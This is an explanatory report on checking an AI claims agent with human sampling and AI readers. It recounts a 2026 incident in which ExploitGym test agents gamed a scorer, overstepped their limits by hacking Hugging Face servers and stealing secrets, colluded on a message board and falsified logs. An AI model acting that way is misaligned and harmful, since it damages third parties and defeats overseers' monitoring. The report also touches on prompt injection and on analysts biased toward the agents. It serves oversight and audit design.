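The rule about retrying a blocked payment would flag the kitchen-floor claim on the day it arrived, but the insurer might not have that rule until somebody had seen the fault. Without it, the claim would have about a 2% chance of being sampled, assuming an average claim of $1,500. If the agent made the same mistake on 20 similar claims a day, reviewers would have about a 94% chance of reading at least one within a week. If they noticed the mistake in half of the affected claims they read, they would have about a 75% chance of catching it at least once in that week.

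The plan also has to cover days when too much work arrives. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists several dangers of running many agents together, including that reviewers can be overloaded before they can intervene. A storm could cause the same overload with one agent. If it doubled claims to 20,000, approvals and flagged claims would take 70 hours, leaving two hours for everything else.

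Without instructions, reviewers would probably shorten each check or drop the random sample, since nobody is waiting for its results. The insurer should decide beforehand to delay some payments, bring in claims handlers from other work, or make the agent stop taking new claims until the queue shrinks. It should keep the random sample, because the agent may make new kinds of mistakes on storm claims.

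## Using AI to read records that are too large for people

Under the review plan in the previous section, people would read about 4% of the insurer's claims. A language model could read the transcripts of all 10,000 every night. At 20,000 tokens per transcript and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, processing all 200 million tokens would cost $200. The model would miss some errors and report others that did not exist. The insurer's reviewers could not reread every transcript to find these mistakes, so they need much faster ways to check the model's work.

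### From searching to investigating

A text search finds exact wording, such as every letter that contains "excludes labour". It takes little computing power, and another auditor can repeat it and get the same result. But it finds only the wording the auditor thought to search for, so this search would miss a letter containing "fitting costs are not covered".

In classification, a language model reads each record and answers a fixed question, for example whether the policy contradicts the reason given in the letter. The model can recognise the same mistake in many wordings. It can also rate how serious each case looks, so that reviewers know where to start. The results depend heavily on the question, so a model asked about false reasons may miss a payment to the wrong account.

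Clustering groups similar records without anyone having to choose a question in advance. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the texts whose numbers are close. It might group 300 letters about labour before anyone at the insurer notices the fault. Someone still has to read a few letters from each group to see what they have in common, and an error that happened only once will not form a group.

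A summary keeps only what the model treats as important in a record. If a transcript is too long for the model to read at once, software can have the model summarise each section and then summarise those summaries. If the summary of one section omits a blocked payment, the final summary will omit it too.

An investigating agent combines these methods. If the insurer asks why payments for water damage fell in March, the agent decides what to search for, reads the results, gives parts of the work to other agents and writes a report. The report should quote the records and give the case number and position of each quotation, so that a reviewer can open the original. Ordinary software can check that each quotation appears there, which detects invented quotations but not important passages that the agent left out.

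### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

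Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. About 1,200 of them left messages for one another on an internal service that supplied their software. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved tasks. About 700 of these agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

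OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report. The outside report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

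The reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had an answer they believed was correct, but they expected the scorer to reject it because they had not obtained it in the intended way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check how an answer was obtained, so the agents could have simply submitted theirs.

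To reach this conclusion, the investigators had to connect messages with the reasoning of the agents that wrote and read them. Network traffic records would have shown the intrusion but not the apparent motive. Because the evidence for the motive comes from chains of thought, it still has their usual weaknesses.

### About 68,000 hours of reading

The investigators' evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files. The entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages once the fragments were reassembled.

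Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at an assumed average of 1 million tokens, or about 750,000 words, they would take a person reading 240 words a minute a very long time:

1,300 × 750,000 words = 975 million words

975 million ÷ 240 ÷ 60 = about 68,000 hours

One person working 1,700 hours a year would need 40 years. Three people working eight hours a day for six days (144 hours in total) could read fewer than three of the transcripts.

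The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from the company. By their last visit, OpenAI was letting them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to send the model 1.3 billion tokens in a little over three minutes. OpenAI also had to switch off safeguards against hacking because they had interfered with the model's analysis of records about hacking.

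The investigators ran 12 classification sweeps over the full set of transcripts. In each sweep, an AI model read every transcript in sections and listed the entries that best showed one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents or trying to warn a person. It explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, returned to the transcripts for context, and wrote reports. The investigators read some of these reports and looked at selected transcript passages themselves.

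The investigators also wanted to know what work the agents were doing on the message board. An AI agent proposed 56 categories, and a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned each message to one of them. The investigators then combined the categories into broader groups, merging attempts to trick the scorer with attempts to tamper with logs because the classifier could not reliably tell them apart.

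This cost about $300 per transcript, much more than a single reading would. If the insurer paid as much per token, reviewing each claim would cost about $6, and reviewing a day's claims about $60,000. The insurer could run one classification sweep over everything each night but would have to save investigating agents for the few cases that warranted them.

### Tracing 100 messages to test the evidence

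For most of the inquiry, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. During their second visit, the investigators tested the set by drawing 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author's transcript for only three.

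OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them to the set. It estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity. The search had therefore missed most of the attack, even though it looked for the things an attacker would mention. If the investigators had stopped there, even a careful reading of all 285 transcripts would have given them only a partial account.

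OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had used a simpler search, looking for any ExploitGym agent that had used the main message board in the relevant week. The investigators drew another 100 messages and had an AI agent search exhaustively for the origins of those messages.

It found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases. In six more, the investigators believe it identified the right agent, or an automatic program that the agent had started, but not the exact action. It could not trace one message. The published results table adds up to 101, so one category is probably off by one.

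Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence intervals are about 95% to almost 100% for the share of messages and about 86% to 97% for the share of activity.

This test works like an accountant's tracing, with the message board as the separate list. It also suits an AI reader, because a person can confirm a match by opening the transcript at the right place. It can't reveal agents that took part without posting a message.

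Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, because its computing environment had reset or the transcript ended early. The agents had also communicated in places that the evidence didn't cover, although the investigators think these held only a small minority of the messages. The agents had falsified entries in some transcripts, but OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

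The transcripts also did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. A timestamp on every tool call would have made these estimates unnecessary.

### Mistakes by the AI analysts

The analysis agents condensed records that would take 68,000 hours to read into well over 1,000 pages of reports. At 500 words a page, reading 1,000 pages once would take about 35 hours, nearly a quarter of the three investigators' 144 hours. The reports were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. For three of the 12 sweeps, the investigators lacked the time to read and use much of the final analysis.

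Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect their report to contain other errors they have not caught.

The sweeps returned false positives and also missed real cases. When the model looked for agents that had considered warning a person, it returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. An early sweep for deception missed a kind of misconduct that investigators later found in at least 96 transcripts, after a sweep with a more specific question led them to it.

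Bias was harder to correct than these mistakes, because GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent with stolen credentials had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a harmless test. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this description was deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

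The analyst was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators did not notice their analysts lying, but they were not confident they would have detected it. They also worried that reading about agents that worked together against the rules might make an analyst more likely to protect those agents.

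Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But the work would have taken a person 40 years, and they say a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

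There were other warnings. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that an internal team had seen unauthorised internet access and an agent using a message board a month earlier. On 4 July the agents used the software service so heavily that it crashed. Responders then discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service and blocked the weakness they had found, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise how significant the messages between agents were. Testing resumed on 7 July.

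OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Software detected the problem and people correctly identified its source, but they underestimated how serious it was. An AI reader that only reported the message board on 27 June would have told them nothing new.

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. Responders therefore no longer have to prove that something is wrong before stopping a test. This will work only if false alarms are fairly rare, because staff who have to stop harmless experiments every day will be under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly.

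The insurer could adopt a similar rule. If its AI reader reports that the agent changed customers' bank details without a request, it should stop payments to those accounts until a reviewer finds an explanation.

### What OpenAI let the investigators see

The outside report does not examine how OpenAI handled the June alert. OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Wijk and colleagues based six of the questions on METR's earlier proposals and added the seventh, about the design of the test, at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation, and the agents' later intrusion into the company's systems. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope.

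A few weeks earlier, METR had proposed much wider access, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares that proposal with what OpenAI provided.

| Access METR wants for a full investigation | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
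| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers in some depth |
| Ability to run classifiers over training data | None, since the origins of the behaviour in training were outside the scope |

OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing the research model. Without the model, the investigators could describe what the agents did, but they could not rerun the agents under slightly different conditions to test whether fewer impossible tasks or a different instruction would have prevented that behavior.

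OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. For intellectual property reasons, it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They accepted no payment apart from the free credits.

Critics object that OpenAI had too much control. Two of them, Arnold and Llerena, write in Common Dreams that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, that can compel companies to supply documents and testimony.

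A company can influence such a report without removing any text, because it decides whether to invite investigators next time. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

On the other hand, OpenAI did more than it had first agreed to. It extended access from two days to six, supplied over 1,000 unredacted transcripts, and helped show that its original selection was incomplete. The published report also contains findings that embarrass the company. Readers can reasonably trust the report as an account of what the transcripts contain, but they cannot determine from it whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack.

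An insurer that hires an outside auditor should settle the terms of the audit before anything goes wrong. The contract could let the auditor draw transcripts directly from the log store, choose the AI model that reads them, and publish its conclusions without the insurer's approval. The insurer could keep the right to remove customers' personal details, as long as the report marks every removal and gives the reason.

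### Testing an AI reader on known cases

Before relying on an AI reader, the insurer can test it on old claims whose errors are already known. The insurer could mix 100 wrong payments with 900 correct ones and count how many the reader flags in each group. The miss rate is the share of wrong payments the reader fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct payments it flags.

Whoever writes the AI reader's instructions should not see all of these cases, because people can keep adjusting a classifier until it catches every example they know. OpenAI believes its present monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it also says it used hindsight to make its reviews of past runs better at finding this kind of behaviour. The attack is therefore a weaker test of such tools than an incident their designers had never seen.

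The test cases should also include prompt injections, because an instruction hidden in an invoice reaches the AI reader too and might lead it to report that the payment was proper. The insurer should repeat the tests whenever it changes the reader's model or instructions.

### Comparing the reader with blind human checks

Testing an AI reader on known cases doesn't measure how many unfamiliar errors it misses. To measure those, people have to check some of the claims it passed. They should not know which claims the AI flagged, because they may look harder at those. They should also decide each claim from scratch. Otherwise, the insurer will count a payment as correct when the reviewer and the AI have both overlooked the same error.

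Suppose the reader flags 400 of a day's 10,000 claims. Reviewers check 100 of the flagged claims and 300 of the others, both chosen at random and mixed together. They find errors in 50 of the flagged claims and three of the others. Applied to the whole day, these results give the following estimates:

| | Wrong payments | Correct payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 96 | 9,504 | 9,600 |
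| Total | 296 | 9,704 | 10,000 |

The reader missed 96 of the 296 wrong payments, or 32%. These made up only 1% of the unflagged claims because that group is so large.

This estimate is very uncertain because the sample contained only three errors. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed errors runs from about 20 to 280. Even if the figure of 200 flagged errors were exact, the miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 58%. The insurer would have to combine several weeks of samples to tell whether a new version of the reader was better.

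The false-alarm rate in this example is only 200 out of 9,704, or about 2%, yet half of all the flags are false. If the agent improved until only 10 payments a day were wrong, the same reader would flag about seven of them, along with about 206 correct ones. Only about 3% of the flags would then be real, and reviewers would face the problem of rare errors again.

### Adding a second, unrelated model

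A second AI reader, like a second human reviewer, can find errors the first one missed only if the two make different mistakes. The insurer should choose a second reader from a different developer, and neither reader should use the same model as the claims agent. Even models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text, so they can still miss some of the same errors.

Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both readers missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 200 errors from reader A's list and 180 from reader B's, and 150 are on both. B found 150 of A's 200 errors, or 75%. If B also found 75% of all errors, the total is 180 / 0.75, or 240. The two lists together contain 230 different errors, so about 10 remain.

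This calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find an error that A found than one that A missed. If both readers have trouble with handwritten invoices, they will find the same errors in the typed ones and leave many more than 10 errors undiscovered. People still need to check a random sample to reveal a weakness that both readers share.

Checking cases where the AI readers disagree is a good use of reviewers' time. A person might see at once that one reader missed a clause, and that clause could become a new test case.

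### Whether AI reading extends human review or replaces it

Supporters of AI reading can point out that often nobody would read the records otherwise. The insurer's random sample would very probably miss a single $2 million payment to a fraudster. An AI reader that missed 32% of such payments would probably still flag it, though perhaps only after the money had gone. People also miss problems when they do review. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, a classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did.

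AI can also search long records for passages for a person to check. Nobody could read through 1.3 billion tokens to find the moment when an agent decided to join an attack, but a person can read the passage once an AI has found it. This lets people apply their judgment to larger records, provided that they open the original record and read enough of the surrounding text.

The argument against using AI to read these records is that people end up trusting the AI that reads them instead of the agent that produced them. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admit that they had to defer substantially to their analysis agents. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, the model that read them and the credits to run it. If that model had deliberately omitted the most damaging evidence, the three investigators could easily have missed it.

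The tools that collect evidence can also become targets. Axios reports that on 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained 956 stored secrets from its systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. In October, METR warned that AI systems could begin to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools used to observe these systems as critical security infrastructure.

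Reviewers can check an AI reader's finding that something happened more easily than a finding that it did not. If the reader flags a labour exclusion as invented by the insurer's agent, a reviewer can settle the matter by comparing the letter with the policy, without trusting the reader. When the reader finds no invented exclusions, the reviewer has no specific passage to check and has to rely on the reader's miss rate.

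The sweep for agents that warned a person returned ten cases. The investigators could check all ten, and none of the agents in them had acted on the idea of warning someone. But the conclusion that no agent in the whole set tried to warn anyone holds only if the sweep didn't miss one that did. Similarly, Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak examples of deception aimed at people, and say their scans cannot rule out stronger ones.

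The insurer can therefore let an AI reader choose claims for its reviewers to correct, even if the reader misses a third of the errors. But if the reader finds no cases of the agent misstating a policy, the insurer should not tell a regulator that this never happens. It should also keep the 10 hours a day that its reviewers spend on randomly chosen claims. Without that random review, it could not tell whether an empty list meant that the agent had stopped making mistakes or that the reader had stopped working properly.
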